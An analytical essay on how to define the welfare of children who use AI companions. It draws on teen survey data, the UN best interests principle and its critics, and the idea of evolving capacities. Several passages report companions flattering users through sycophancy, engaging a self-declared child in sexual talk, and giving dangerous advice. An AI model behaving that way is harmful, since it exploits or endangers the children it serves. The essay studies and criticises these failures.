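# Defining the welfare of a minor who uses an AI companion

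## AI companions, the minors who use them, and the question of their welfare

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for a continuing personal relationship. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi are designed for this and offer characters that act as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general chatbots built to answer questions and do tasks, but the term also covers them when someone uses them as companions, for example by returning every evening to talk over the day. Many users of AI companions are minors, meaning people under 18.

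### The parts a designer controls

Companions of both kinds run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a conversation plausibly. The model by itself has no fixed character and keeps no record of the user. Developers add the character and the memory, and make many other design choices.

Developers write behaviour rules in ordinary language, such as which subjects the system refuses, what it does when a user mentions self-harm, and whether it may claim to be human. They can place these rules in front of the model at the start of each conversation, train the model to follow them, or do both. They also choose the training signal, a score that marks some replies as better than others. The score can come from paid raters, users pressing thumbs-up, or a second model, and training makes high-scoring replies more common. A score based on users' approval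 tends to favour replies that agree with the user. Researchers call the result sycophancy, and Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey report for the American non-profit Common Sense Media, count it among the features that make companions so engaging.

In Firmino and Vosloo (2025), *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, an interview published by UNICEF, Samia Firmino describes a year of research on more than 100 companions. Users see a companion's persona and can often set its skin tone, hair, gender and temperament. Some apps also sell virtual flowers or chocolates to give to it. Memory stores details from earlier conversations, which the software feeds back to the model, and it is most of what makes the relationship a continuing one. Notifications let the software start a conversation, and some companions send texts, voice notes or "selfies" unprompted.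 Developers can also limit sessions by capping the minutes per day or prompting users to take a break. Robb and Mann ask companies to build in both, especially for heavy users who show signs of distress.

These choices can lead companions built on the same general technology to treat the same child in opposite ways. When Firmino told the apps she tested that she was a child, most of the responses raised serious safety concerns, and some apps went straight into explicit sexual conversation. One app, however, asked for the user's age, adjusted its replies and urged the user to report harmful behaviour. She analysed only 11 apps in depth, before July 2025, so her results are a poor guide to how any product behaves now.

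### Why supporting the user's goals is not enough

A developer can instruct an AI system to support its user's goals, and for a spreadsheet assistant that may be enough. A companion is present for much more of a person's life, and eventually what the user asks for will differ from what would be good for them, as when a lonely person wants to cancel on friends and stay in to chat. To notice or respond to this conflict, the system needs some account of what is good for the user.

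With an adult, the developer can reasonably avoid defining welfare by deferring to whatever the adult would endorse on reflection. The adult may choose badly, but the choice is theirs to make. This approach fits a child poorly, because the child's goals are still forming, and so is the judgement that is supposed to correct them. A companion that talks to the child every day may be helping to form those goals. A designer therefore can't treat either the goals or the judgement as fixed when working out what is good for the child. Ignoring what the child wants would still be a poor way to care for them, particularly at 16.

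### How many minors use companions, and for what

Four recent surveys give an idea of the scale. Common Sense Media commissioned two, one for Robb and Mann's report and one for its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran the third and published it in two parts. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports which chatbots teenagers use, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports what they use them for. The fourth, reported in UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (June 2026), covers Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia.

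| Source | Who answered | Question on personal use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | "Which of the following describes how you use or view AI companions?" | 33% of all teenagers chose a social or relational use, including 12% for emotional or mental health support |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" | 16% of all teenagers for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
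| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | "How often do you use AI for...?" | 37% of AI users for discussing feelings or personal problems, 40% for practising conversations or social skills |
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet-using children aged 12–17 in each of ten countries, surveys ending early 2025 | Reasons for using AI | 11% of AI users for advice about things that worry them |

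The table omits the best-known figure, which comes from Robb and Mann, who found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. The most comparable figure from Pew is Faverio and Sidoti's finding that 9% had ever used Character.ai, against 59% for ChatGPT. The results are compatible because the two surveys measured different things. Robb and Mann showed respondents a definition that began with "digital friends or characters" and also included ChatGPT or Claude when used as companions. Pew asked about six named products, of which only Character.ai is a companion app, so 9% is a minimum for the use of companion apps overall. Together, the surveys suggest that most companion use by American teenagers takes place on general chatbots. If so, the question of a child's welfare applies to a company even if it never intended to build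 a companion.

The two American surveys from 2025 both found that 12% of all teenagers used AI for emotional support, although they worded the question differently. Common Sense Media's 2026 figure of 37% probably does not reflect a large increase. It covers only children who use AI, and is equivalent to roughly 32% of the whole sample. "Discussing your feelings or personal problems" is also a broader description than getting emotional support. And the 37% includes 14% who do it less than once a month, while only about 13% of young AI users do it weekly or daily. UNICEF's figure is much lower, at 11% of children who had used AI. Only 38% of the children surveyed in its ten countries had done so, so this is about 4% of the internet-using children surveyed. That fieldwork ended early in 2025, and use has very likely grown since.

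The companion is a minor part of most of these children's lives. Users in Robb and Mann's 2025 survey most often gave entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%) as their reasons for using one. Four in five spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 56% of children said they would turn first to a trusted adult about their feelings, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. But 14% of children who often feel lonely chose a chatbot, and a third of the companion users in the 2025 survey had taken an important or serious matter to a companion instead of a person. Designing for the average user would therefore mean designing for a child who needs little care.

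The published margins of error do not cover all the uncertainty in these figures. Pew reached teenagers through their parents, as did SSRS, the firm behind *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). In Pew's survey, 449 parents, more than a fifth of the eligible households, declined to let researchers contact their child, and nobody knows how those children use chatbots. Robb and Mann drew 341 teenagers, about a third of their sample, from a panel without random selection, according to the method note in EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). They also put some questions to everyone, including the 28% who had never tried a companion. Their finding that 31% of teenagers rate conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with friends therefore combines the experiences of users with the guesses of non-users.

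Individual cases, more than percentages, made minors' use of AI companions a public issue. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. Robb and Mann write that he had developed an emotional attachment to an AI companion, and that his death brought national attention to the dangers. BusinessGhana's *Hopefully not Grok's companions …* reported that by mid-2025 Character.AI faced a lawsuit in Florida over the suicide and another in Texas that accused it of promoting violence. In November 2025 the company ended open-ended chat for minors, a step that Robb, in a slide presentation of *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, connects with lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides. The death, the lawsuits and the policy change are established, but the claim that a companion caused or contributed to a death is an allegation, which neither a lawsuit nor a product change proves.

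### What a child wants, what keeps a child using a product, and what is good for the child

A stated preference is what the child says they want. Engagement is how often and how long the child uses the product. Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well the child's life is going for the child.

Suppose a 14-year-old asks a companion to continue a role-play at one in the morning on a school night. Continuing grants the request and lengthens the session, but the child loses sleep. Conversely, a shy child might use a companion to rehearse starting a conversation, try it at school, and then have no further use for the app. Engagement falls to nothing, and the child is better off. Something like this may be fairly common, since 39% of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey reported using a social skill in real life that they had practised with a companion. However, these are the teenagers' own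 reports, and nobody checked whether the practice helped.

Developers can easily measure engagement, which their servers log routinely. They can also get a fair idea of users' preferences from ratings and requests. The logs don't record welfare, so a team that wants to improve it has to measure it separately, and will always be tempted to use engagement or preferences as a substitute.

Among children who use AI daily, 42% told Common Sense Media that a month without it would be somewhat or very hard. The organisation treats this as a sign of dependency, and it could be, but a child might also find a month without a bicycle hard. The answer is evidence of a strong habit, but it doesn't show whether the habit is good for the child. Measures of engagement generally have the same limitation.

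Stated preferences have a different weakness, which is that they depend on what the child believes the companion is. In the same survey, 40% of the children thought that AI is responsible for what it says, and only 35% rejected the claim that AI can tell true things from false ones. The second item is crude, since current models can catch many factual errors, and without an adult comparison group these figures don't show whether children are unusually confused. Still, a child who confides in a companion believing that it is accountable for its advice, as a teacher or an aunt would be, is mistaken about what they are confiding in.

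Parents often lack the information they would need to judge a minor's welfare in the minor's place. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said that they use chatbots, while 51% of parents said that their teenager does and 28% were unsure. Across UNICEF's ten countries, 12% of parents or caregivers had ever used AI themselves. Parents and teenagers also disagree about the use of chatbots for emotional support or advice. McClain and colleagues found that 58% of parents would not be comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot this way, and only 18% would.

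### Keeping minors out, or designing for them

One response is to keep minors away from companions altogether. Common Sense Media, in *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026), holds that AI companionship is not safe for anyone under 18. Robb and Mann made the same recommendation a year earlier, citing tests in which companions readily produced sexual material and dangerous advice. Their recommendation was to stand until platforms had reliable age checks and had redesigned their products to remove emotional manipulation and dependency. Excluding minors requires knowing who is a minor, but most of the apps that Firmino studied relied on a self-declared age, an email address or open guest access. Developers of general chatbots that admit teenagers for homework must also decide when a conversation about homework has become companionship.

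The other response is to accept that minors will use these systems and to design for them. UNICEF asks developers to set safeguards for privacy, content and inappropriate interactions to their highest level by default. Firmino wants safety built into every companion app, whatever its intended audience, arguing that children gain access anyway. But default safeguards mostly cover what a companion must avoid. A designer who also wants to specify what it should do for a child needs a standard for what is good for the child. The candidate with the longest legal history is the best interests principle in the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

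## The best interests of the child: what the principle requires and who may apply it

The phrase "best interests of the child" is older than the Convention. It appeared in the UN's 1959 Declaration of the Rights of the Child, and welfare authorities relied on it, without agreed criteria, when they intervened in families. *The best interests of the child in the digital environment* (Livingstone, Cantwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts how officials could separate children from parents who were poor or unmarried and call this best for the child, without looking at what that child needed.

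In 1989 states made the phrase part of a treaty, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and tied it to a list of rights. Under Article 3(1), "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children by public or private social welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures. The article does not define the phrase. The main official interpretation is *General comment No. 14* (2013) from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the group of independent experts that monitors how states carry out the Convention. The Committee's general comments are authoritative guidance but, unlike the treaty, do not bind states.

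### What Article 3 requires

According to the Committee, a decision in a child's best interests should aim to secure both the full and effective enjoyment of every right in the Convention and the child's whole development, including its physical, mental, spiritual, moral, psychological and social aspects. "Enjoyment" here means actually having and using a right. No right in the Convention ranks above another, and an adult's opinion of what is best for a child cannot override the duty to respect all of the child's rights.

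The Committee calls best interests a threefold concept. It is a right, because a child can demand that decision-makers assess his or her interests and give them priority, and can go to court if they don't. It is a principle of interpretation, under which a law with more than one possible reading should be read in the way that best serves the child. It is also a rule of procedure, which requires anyone making a decision that affects children to evaluate its likely good and bad effects on them. Decision-makers must be able to explain what they took the child's interests to be, which criteria they used and how they weighed those interests against everything else. A product team could adopt this procedural rule most readily, because it can be followed before anyone knows the right answer.

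The "actions" the principle covers include services, proposals and failures to act, and an action can "concern" children without being aimed at them, as a transport policy does. A general chatbot that teenagers use as a companion therefore concerns children. The Committee does not expect a full formal process for every action that affects a child, but it wants more protection and more detailed procedures where the impact will be major.

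Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration", which gives them substantial weight but allows other considerations to prevail. Article 21 sets a stronger standard for adoption, where the child's interests are "the paramount consideration" and decide the matter. When the child's interests conflict with other people's rights under Article 3, the decision-maker should first look for a compromise and then weigh the competing rights, giving more weight to what serves the child. The Committee justifies this priority by children's dependency, maturity, legal status and frequent lack of a voice, which make their interests easy to overlook. A decision-maker who goes against the child's interests must state exactly which considerations prevailed and why.

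Guidance for companies sometimes weakens this requirement. *Best Interests*, a guide for product developers from the children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation, calls on them to give children's wellbeing and development "at least equal consideration" with business interests. Equal weight is less than the Committee requires, although the guide also repeats the Committee's point that children's interests have high priority. The guide is right that the principle allows companies to profit from products that children use, but they may not give revenue the same weight as the child's interests.

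### How an assessment works

The Committee divides a formal decision into two steps. In the first, the assessment, the decision-maker identifies which elements of the child's situation are relevant, establishes the facts about each and weighs them. The second, the determination, is the formal process, with strict safeguards, that turns the assessment into a decision. The Committee names seven elements, in no order of rank, and allows decision-makers to add others compatible with the Convention. The right-hand column below illustrates how each might arise when a child uses an AI companion.

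| Element | What it covers | How it might arise with a companion |
|---|---|---|
| The child's views | The child's own opinions, with weight according to age and maturity | A 13-year-old wants the companion to remember less about her |
| Identity | Sex, sexual orientation, national origin, religion, culture, personality | A boy asks whether he can be both gay and religious |
| Family environment and relations | Parents, extended family, friends, school and wider ties | After a quarrel with a friend, a child wants to talk only to the companion |
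| Care, protection and safety | Emotional care, affection and material needs, as well as safety from violence, harassment and exploitation | A role-play with a 14-year-old turns sexual |
| Vulnerability | Disability, minority or refugee status, past abuse and similar circumstances | A child mentions being hit at home |
| Health | The child's condition, the choice of treatment, access to health information | A girl asks how much weight she can lose in a week |
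| Education | Good formal and informal learning, including joyful activities | A child wants the companion to write an essay for him |

The weight of each element depends on the others and on the case. Elements can conflict, as with the Committee's example of a child whose family environment is worth preserving but whose parents may be violent. Decision-makers should resolve such conflicts by referring back to the two aims, rights and development. Where protecting a child would restrict the child's freedom, age and maturity should guide the balance. Because children's capacities evolve, the Committee prefers measures that can be revised to irreversible ones, and asks decision-makers to consider how the child may develop in the short and long term. A limit on late-night chats is therefore easier to defend than a permanent record of what the user confided at 12, because a developer can loosen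 the limit as the user grows up.

The safeguards require that the child be told about the process and have a chance to express views, through a representative if necessary. Trained professionals gather and verify the facts. People with expertise in child development assess the child's best interests, if possible as a team from several disciplines. They should work quickly, because delay does particular harm to children, who experience time differently from adults. In court, the child needs a legal representative. The decision must come with written reasons, including the reason for any departure from the child's wishes, and must be open to appeal or revision.

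The Committee also calls for a child rights impact assessment of laws, policies and budgets. Assessors predict how a proposal would affect children and their rights, paying special attention to groups it would affect differently. They use the Convention as their framework, consult children and outside experts, draw on research, recommend changes or alternatives, and publish the result. A later evaluation measures the actual effects. A developer could do the same before introducing, for example, a feature that lets a companion send the first message of the day.

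### Protection, parental wishes and enjoyment

In ordinary speech, "in the child's best interests" can mean that something keeps the child safe, that the parents want it, or that the child likes it. All three are relevant to the child's best interests, but none is equivalent to them.

A companion that refused to discuss drugs could not give dangerous advice about them, but it would also withhold information that children have a right to seek. An English pupil whom Livingstone and colleagues quote pointed out that a child who had learned nothing about drugs wouldn't know how to react to someone offering them. Safety is one part of one element on the Committee's list, though Livingstone and colleagues expect a genuine risk of harm to outweigh most other considerations. They also warn against asking the best-interests question where a right already settles the matter. Children have a right to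 protection from sexual exploitation, and a company that weighed this right against other factors would make it negotiable. The sexual conversations that some apps began with Firmino after she said she was a child therefore need no best-interests analysis.

Parents are in a different position from companies, since Article 18 of the Convention makes the child's best interests their basic concern. They also tend to know the child better than any official. But the Committee says that some parents abuse the concept by using it to defend their own interests in custody disputes. Suppose a father sets a companion to avoid all talk of contraception with his 16-year-old daughter. His wish is relevant, but it can't settle the matter, because the Committee holds that adolescents need adequate sexual and reproductive health information. Livingstone and colleagues similarly argue that laws that protect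 children only by requiring parental consent can give parents undue control over what a child may do online, and a parent who monitors everything may deprive the child of both privacy and access to information.

Every assessment includes the child's views about what should happen, and these can conflict with what the child enjoys. A teenager might love a companion's flattery and, when asked, say that she would be better off with less of it. Enjoyment still has some weight of its own. The Committee describes education as a chance for joyful activities as well as an investment in the future, and a companion that tried to make every conversation a means of self-improvement would apply the principle poorly. A decision-maker may override the child's wishes if following them would endanger the child's interests, provided the reasons are documented and open to review.

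### One child and children as a group

Article 3 protects children both individually and collectively. For a decision about one child, the Committee requires an assessment of that child's circumstances and warns against substituting the interests of children in general. For a decision about a group, the decision-maker looks at the group's circumstances and should hear a representative sample of its members. Livingstone and colleagues think the collective form fits the digital environment best, and that individual interests come in mainly through complaints and redress.

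That describes a video platform well, because a design team sets defaults for everyone. A companion is harder to classify. The developer writes one set of behaviour rules for all minors, but each reply goes to one child, about that child's own life. For example, a rule might say that a companion should encourage an upset child to talk to a parent. This is probably good advice for most children, but it could be dangerous for a child whose parent is the cause of the distress. The rule would look good on an average across users, which would hide the danger because many small benefits can add up to more than one serious harm.

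The Committee says that such conflicts should be resolved case by case, by balancing the interests and looking for a compromise. In this case, the companion could suggest a trusted adult and let the child say who that is. Some conflicts will be harder to resolve. The Committee also insists that two children in the same vulnerable situation may have different best interests, so a developer who adds a single "vulnerable user" setting is still treating a group of children alike, though a smaller group.

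### The indeterminacy objection

American family courts have decided custody disputes by the child's best interests for decades. In the best-known criticism of the standard, *Child-Custody Adjudication*, Mnookin (1975) argued that the standard yields no answer in most contested custody cases. He reaffirmed the argument in *Child Custody Revisited* (2014).

Mnookin, a law professor, treats the judge's task as a problem in decision theory. For each possible home, a judge would list the ways in which the child's life could go, estimate the probability p of each, and give each a value u for how good it would be for the child. The best home is the one with the highest sum of p × u. Schneider (1991), in *Discretion, Rules, and Law*, a study of judicial discretion that is partly a reply to Mnookin, identifies three things that a judge would need for this and usually lacks. The argument then runs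 as follows:

1. To find out what is best for a particular child, a judge needs facts about the child's life, a way to predict the results of each option, and values by which to compare the results.
2. Judges often lack even rudimentary facts about how the child lives with each parent.
3. No psychological theory gives confident predictions of the long-term effects on an individual child.
4. Society has no clear consensus on values, for instance on whether a child's happiness matters more than virtue, or the next few years more than the distant future.
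5. In most contested cases, therefore, the standard does not determine the outcome, and the judge's own preferences fill the gap, perhaps without the judge noticing.

The fourth premise would cause trouble even if science solved the problem with the third. A judge who knew for certain that a girl would be happier with her mother and better educated with her father would still have to decide which was better for her. Mnookin adds that it is unfair for similar cases to end differently because different judges heard them. Many American states have since given their judges lists of factors to consider. Mnookin thinks this has helped little, because the lists include everything that could matter and leave most of the criteria open-ended. The same criticism applies to the Committee's seven elements, which are deliberately unranked.

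Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, drew a more radical conclusion in *Solomonic Judgments* (1987), subtitled *Against the Best Interest of the Child*. According to a summary by the bookseller Akademika, he argues that a quick rule would serve the child better than a long dispute when neither parent is patently unfit and the court is unlikely to discover which is better. He assumes that a long dispute is bad for the child while it lasts, so trying to find the better parent may do more harm than the result can repair. He considers three rules: a presumption for the mother, a presumption for the parent who has done most of the caring, and a coin toss. The presumptions may be preferable in the short and medium term, but he sees a case for the coin toss in the long term. In *Taming Chance* (1987), his lectures on decisions by lottery, Elster suggests that few people would accept a coin toss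 because they are reluctant to admit that reasons cannot settle a decision and prefer "the rituals of reason".

Defenders of the Convention have two replies. The first is that rights limit the possible answers. The standard Mnookin criticised left judges to find values wherever they could, whereas the Committee specifies the purpose of the assessment and excludes any element contrary to the Convention's rights. A decision-maker can't conclude that a child is best off without schooling, or that a cultural tradition excuses violence. This weakens the fourth premise, since nearly every state has accepted the list of rights. But the Committee also refuses to rank the rights, so when privacy conflicts with safety, the decision-maker has to weigh them without guidance on how much weight to give each.

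The second reply is procedural. Verified facts and trained assessors address the second premise, and written reasons and appeals expose the hidden preferences in the conclusion. NetChoice, an American trade association of technology companies, complained in a lawsuit against a Californian design code that "best interests" and "well-being" are so subjective that firms would have to guess what they mean. Livingstone and colleagues, who put great trust in procedure, answer that an independent determination, based on an impact assessment, exists precisely to eliminate the subjectivity. "Eliminate" is too strong, because two careful panels could follow every safeguard and still disagree about how much risk a 15-year-old should take for the sake of independence, and no procedure supplies the long-range predictions that psychology lacks. Elster would recognise the procedure as a ritual, but it is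 a useful one because it catches factual mistakes, gives the child a hearing, and leaves a record that others can challenge.

Schneider defends discretion more modestly. He accepts that the standard is open, but observes that judges work under many constraints and that fixed rules also fail, by treating unlike cases alike. He recommends that courts and legislatures look for patterns in decided cases, write rules where patterns appear and leave discretion elsewhere. Designers of AI companions could work similarly, and they have the advantage over judges of seeing how thousands of similar conversations turned out.

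Mnookin himself also limited the objection by noting that some cases are easy, because people agree about what is very bad even when they disagree about what is best. Choosing between two options does not require a theory of the good life if only one exposes a child to a substantial risk of serious harm in the near future. Many of the worst failures of companions, such as encouraging self-harm or drawing a child into sexual talk, are of this kind. A developer's remaining choices also tend to be easier to reverse than a custody order.

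In one respect, though, indeterminacy is worse for a companion than for a court. A judge who privately values obedience over independence imposes that preference only on the families in that court, but if a developer's staff write the same preference into a companion's behaviour rules, it affects every child who uses the product. Elster's point about the harm that inquiry can do also applies here. To assess a child's interests properly, a companion would have to ask the child about family, health and friendships and store the answers, which would itself be a serious intrusion on privacy.

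### Who may determine a child's best interests

In a report funded by the 5Rights Foundation, Livingstone and colleagues argue that companies should not determine what is in a child's best interests.

Article 3 places its duties on states and on social welfare institutions. In an earlier comment, the Committee extended the term "social welfare institutions" to businesses that provide direct services such as foster care, health care, education or detention facilities. Livingstone and colleagues conclude that digital services, with rare exceptions, fall outside this category. They find the same division of roles in General comment No. 25 (2021), which applies the Convention to the digital environment. It requires states to ensure that every child's best interests are a primary consideration in the provision, regulation, design, management and use of digital technology, with public authorities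 setting and enforcing the standards and companies meeting them.

Another reason is that a company has a stake in the outcome. Competition pushes it to put revenue first, and "best interests" is flexible enough that it can pick whichever right suits the product. A companion developer could cite the child's freedom of expression to defend unlimited chat, without mentioning health or sleep. Livingstone and colleagues also doubt that a company acting alone can meet the procedural demands, which include robust evidence, professionals who understand both child development and the technology, consultation with children, and independence.

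The argument from the text of Article 3 is the weakest of these. In General comment No. 14, the Committee reads "social welfare institutions" broadly, to include private organisations that provide services critical to children's rights alongside public services or as an alternative to them. A companion marketed to teenagers as emotional support is closer to this description than a video app is. The Committee also hopes that its comment will guide private-sector decisions, including those of profit-making firms. The conflict of interest is a stronger reason because it would remain however lawyers defined the term.

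Livingstone and colleagues use Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as their example. Meta drew on design sessions with children to develop a "best interests of the child framework" for its product teams, which reduced the principle to six considerations. Three of the six concern families, parents and guardians, but the critics argue that these people must not become a substitute for the company's own responsibility. The critics also object that the framework mentions neither known harms nor likely long-term effects, and does not call for an independent and accountable determination. Another consideration puts children's needs ahead of Meta's commercial interests. Meta's examples were private accounts by default for teenagers, a prompt to take a break, and restrictions on messages from adults. The critics accept that these are valuable, but point out that none of them limits how Meta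 makes money from children's data.

This last criticism is the strongest, since a promise to put children first means little until keeping it requires giving something up. Some of the others are weaker. Livingstone and colleagues fault Meta for writing "teens" and "youth" where the Convention has "children", which is a matter of wording. They also cite legal action by 42 attorneys general over allegedly addictive and harmful products, but these were allegations and don't show that the framework itself was defective.

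Companies still have much to do. Livingstone and colleagues want them to respect all of children's rights whether or not a state enforces them, just as a manufacturer of a product not meant for children must still take steps to keep it from hurting them. Companies should work out whether children are likely to use a service, consult children and independent experts, and document how they resolved conflicts between rights. Where profit and children's interests seem to conflict, a company should describe the conflict and submit it to the public authority. The main tool is the child rights impact assessment, which in principle the company itself carries out before any determination. In General comment No. 25, the Committee asks states to require businesses to carry out these assessments and publish the results.

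UNICEF has turned the idea into a practical method, the D-CRIA Toolbox, which includes guidelines for technology companies. Özkul and Vosloo (2026), in the UNICEF article *The evolving digital landscape and best interests of the child*, describe such assessments as the procedural safeguard for children's best interests online. However, a company that assesses its own product has a stake in the result, so the assessment's value depends heavily on publication and on an outside body with the power to demand changes.

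Often there may be no such body. Livingstone and colleagues recommend that states establish one or extend the remit of an existing regulator. Özkul, who also co-wrote that report, and Vosloo note that laws and policies mention the principle more and more often but offer little guidance on how to apply it. Meanwhile, AI companions answer children every day. A developer should decline to certify its product as being in children's best interests, but it can't avoid having a view of what is good for them, because each behaviour rule already contains one.

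American developers have a further reason for uncertainty. The United States has signed the Convention but is the only country that has not ratified it, as Livingstone and colleagues noted in 2024. They take the signature to mean that the country must not act contrary to the treaty, but the general law of treaties requires only that a signatory refrain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose. Either way, Article 3 does not bind the American government as it binds the 196 states that have accepted the treaty. Even in those states, the treaty applies to companies mainly through national law. An American company with users abroad will therefore encounter the principle in other countries' laws, and may adopt it voluntarily at home.

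### Everyday decisions and a companion's replies

Paragraph 86 of General comment No. 14 offers a way to think about the replies themselves. The Committee says that people who make daily decisions about children, such as parents, guardians and teachers, need not strictly follow the two-step procedure, but their decisions must still respect and reflect the child's best interests. Someone can therefore follow the principle without a formal determination, and a large part of a child's life depends on people doing so. Even if Livingstone and colleagues are right that determination belongs to states, their claim does not settle how everyone else should behave.

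The Committee wrote this paragraph about people in 2013, so applying it to software is an argument by analogy. The analogy has some force. If a girl tells her AI companion that she hates her new school and wants to stay at home tomorrow, the companion has to answer on the spot, as her mother would. Nobody could convene a panel for every such message, and a better reply can usually undo most of the harm done by a clumsy one.

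But the mother has more information than the companion. She has seen her daughter come home from school, she can ring the teacher, and she will notice tomorrow whether the mood has passed. The companion has only the girl's account and any earlier ones stored in its memory, so it cannot check whether she is being bullied, exaggerating or making up a story. A formal assessor would have to verify the facts, and parents and teachers do so informally all the time.

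Lack of training is a weaker objection, since most parents have none either. But parents have known the child for a long time and are legally responsible for the results, and teachers have training and colleagues who can correct them. A language model can summarize child psychology competently, which may lead a child to think an expert has considered their case when no qualified person has.

Commercial interest separates a companion from a parent more sharply. A companion's developer may earn more when the child keeps talking, which isn't usually true of parents, even when they are tired, selfish or wrong. Sycophancy can also appear in thousands of replies without any employee choosing it.

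One change to a companion's behaviour rules alters conversations with perhaps millions of children on the same day, far more than the single class affected by a teacher's bad habit. Such a change is therefore more like a new school policy or a law than a remark by a teacher, and the Committee wants consultation and an impact assessment before policies and laws are adopted.

The most reasonable way to apply paragraph 86 to companions is therefore to formally assess the rules they follow, but not each reply. These rules cover what the companion remembers, when it sends notifications, which personas it offers to minors and how it responds to distress. Developers can assess them in advance, publish their reasoning, let outsiders challenge it and measure the effects afterwards. Individual replies can then be informal, as a teacher's remarks are within a school's policies.

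Some conversations are too serious for that informality. If a boy says that his stepfather beats him, or asks whether he should run away tonight, the response requires verified facts, trained people and someone accountable for what happens next. A companion can offer none of these, so its most defensible response is to help him reach a person or service that can. If he refuses, how much weight his refusal should carry depends partly on what he can understand and judge, which a formal assessor would try to find out by meeting him.

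## Evolving capacities: what a child can judge, and when

Two articles of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) are relevant to how much a child's own judgement should count. Article 12 gives every child who can form a view the right to express it in all matters affecting the child, and requires adults to give that view "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". Article 5 requires states to respect the right and duty of parents, or of others legally responsible for a child, to guide the child in exercising rights, provided the guidance is given "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child".

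Article 12 lets a child insist on a serious hearing, but an adult still makes the decision. Article 5 goes further, because it implies that parents should pass decisions to the child as the child becomes able and willing to make them. This was new in international law. Varadan (2019) recounts in *The Principle of Evolving Capacities under the UN Convention* that neither the 1924 and 1959 declarations on children nor the first drafts of the Convention contained any idea of capacity.

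In its *Statement on article 5 of the Convention* (2023), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that as children come to know and understand more, parents should turn direction into reminders and advice, and later into an exchange between equals. The Committee sets no age for this. It also warns adults against using a child's immaturity as an excuse for authoritarian control.

Article 5 gives a companion's developer no authority to direct anyone, because the developer is not legally responsible for the child in the article's sense. The principle still applies to the developer's product. In General comment No. 25, the Committee asks states to ensure that digital services suit children's evolving capacities. In General comment No. 20 (2016), on adolescence, it says the balance between freedom and protection should take into account, among other things, the level of risk, the potential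 for exploitation, and the fact that competence develops faster in some areas than in others.

### Development, participation and protection

Gerison Lansdown's *The Evolving Capacities of the Child* (2005), written for UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, is the standard account of the principle. Lansdown interprets the principle in three ways, each of which places its own obligation on the state.

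On the developmental reading of "evolving capacities", children acquire capacities when their rights are fulfilled, so states must provide the schooling, play, health care and security that this takes. On the participatory reading, adults must respect the capacities a child already has by shifting responsibility to the child. On the protective reading, children are entitled to protection from activities likely to harm them because their capacities are still incomplete.

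Suppose a 14-year-old tells a companion that a teacher humiliated her in class and asks it to write a complaint. Under the developmental reading, it is better for the companion to help her work out what she wants to say, so that she can write it herself next time. Under the participatory reading, she decides whether to complain. Under the protective reading, the companion should direct her to an adult who can act if her account suggests abuse. A developer who considered only the protective reading would probably have the companion send every such child to a parent, including the many who could have managed with a little help.

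Lansdown draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who observed a gap between what people can do alone and what they can do with the help of someone more capable. A child's capacity therefore depends partly on the support around them. She adds that autonomy requires desire and opportunity as well as capacity. Adults also fail a child when they push a decision onto them that they don't want to make, and an AI companion could do the same by answering every worry with "it's up to you".

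UNICEF Innocenti's *Growing with Rights* (2026), an update of the study, keeps the three readings and pays more attention to how they conflict.

### A fixed age or a test of understanding

Laws usually determine capacity by age. Where the voting age is 18, for example, a 17-year-old cannot vote, however well informed. The alternative is a functional test of whether a particular person can understand and weigh a particular decision.

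The best-known functional test for children comes from an English case. In 1980 the British health department advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, give contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge. Victoria Gillick, a mother of several daughters, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. She lost in the House of Lords in 1985, by three judges to two. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide gives way once a child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what the doctor proposes. A girl had to understand the medical advice, the moral and family questions, including her relationship with her parents, and the emotional consequences of a pregnancy. Lord Fraser added that the doctor should try to persuade the girl to tell her parents and should be satisfied that her best interests required treatment without their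 consent.

"Gillick competence" is judged separately for each decision. A 14-year-old may be competent to consent to a vaccination but not to experimental surgery. In the early 1990s the English Court of Appeal held that a court could overrule even a competent minor who refused treatment. The judges evidently considered the stakes as well as the child's understanding, but critics find the ruling hard to reconcile with the test, because understanding a treatment should count equally whether the child accepts or refuses it.

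UNICEF Innocenti calls age alone an inadequate proxy for capacity but accepts that some legal age limits are necessary. These positions are consistent. A fixed age will misclassify many children, but everyone knows the limit in advance, nobody has to question a child about private matters, and an adult who wants something from a 13-year-old can't get around the limit by insisting that she is mature. Lansdown similarly thinks that a legal framework flexible enough to fit every child would risk exposing children to exploitation and abuse.

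Many rules combine fixed ages with judgement about the individual. *Observational research with adolescents* cites an American commission that would let researchers go without parental permission for "mature minors", but only where a study carries little more than minimal risk. A developer could adopt this pattern fairly directly. It could set fixed ages for matters such as sexual role-play, where a mistake is serious and a company has an interest in making it, and judge each minor individually where the stakes are low.

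### When judgement matures

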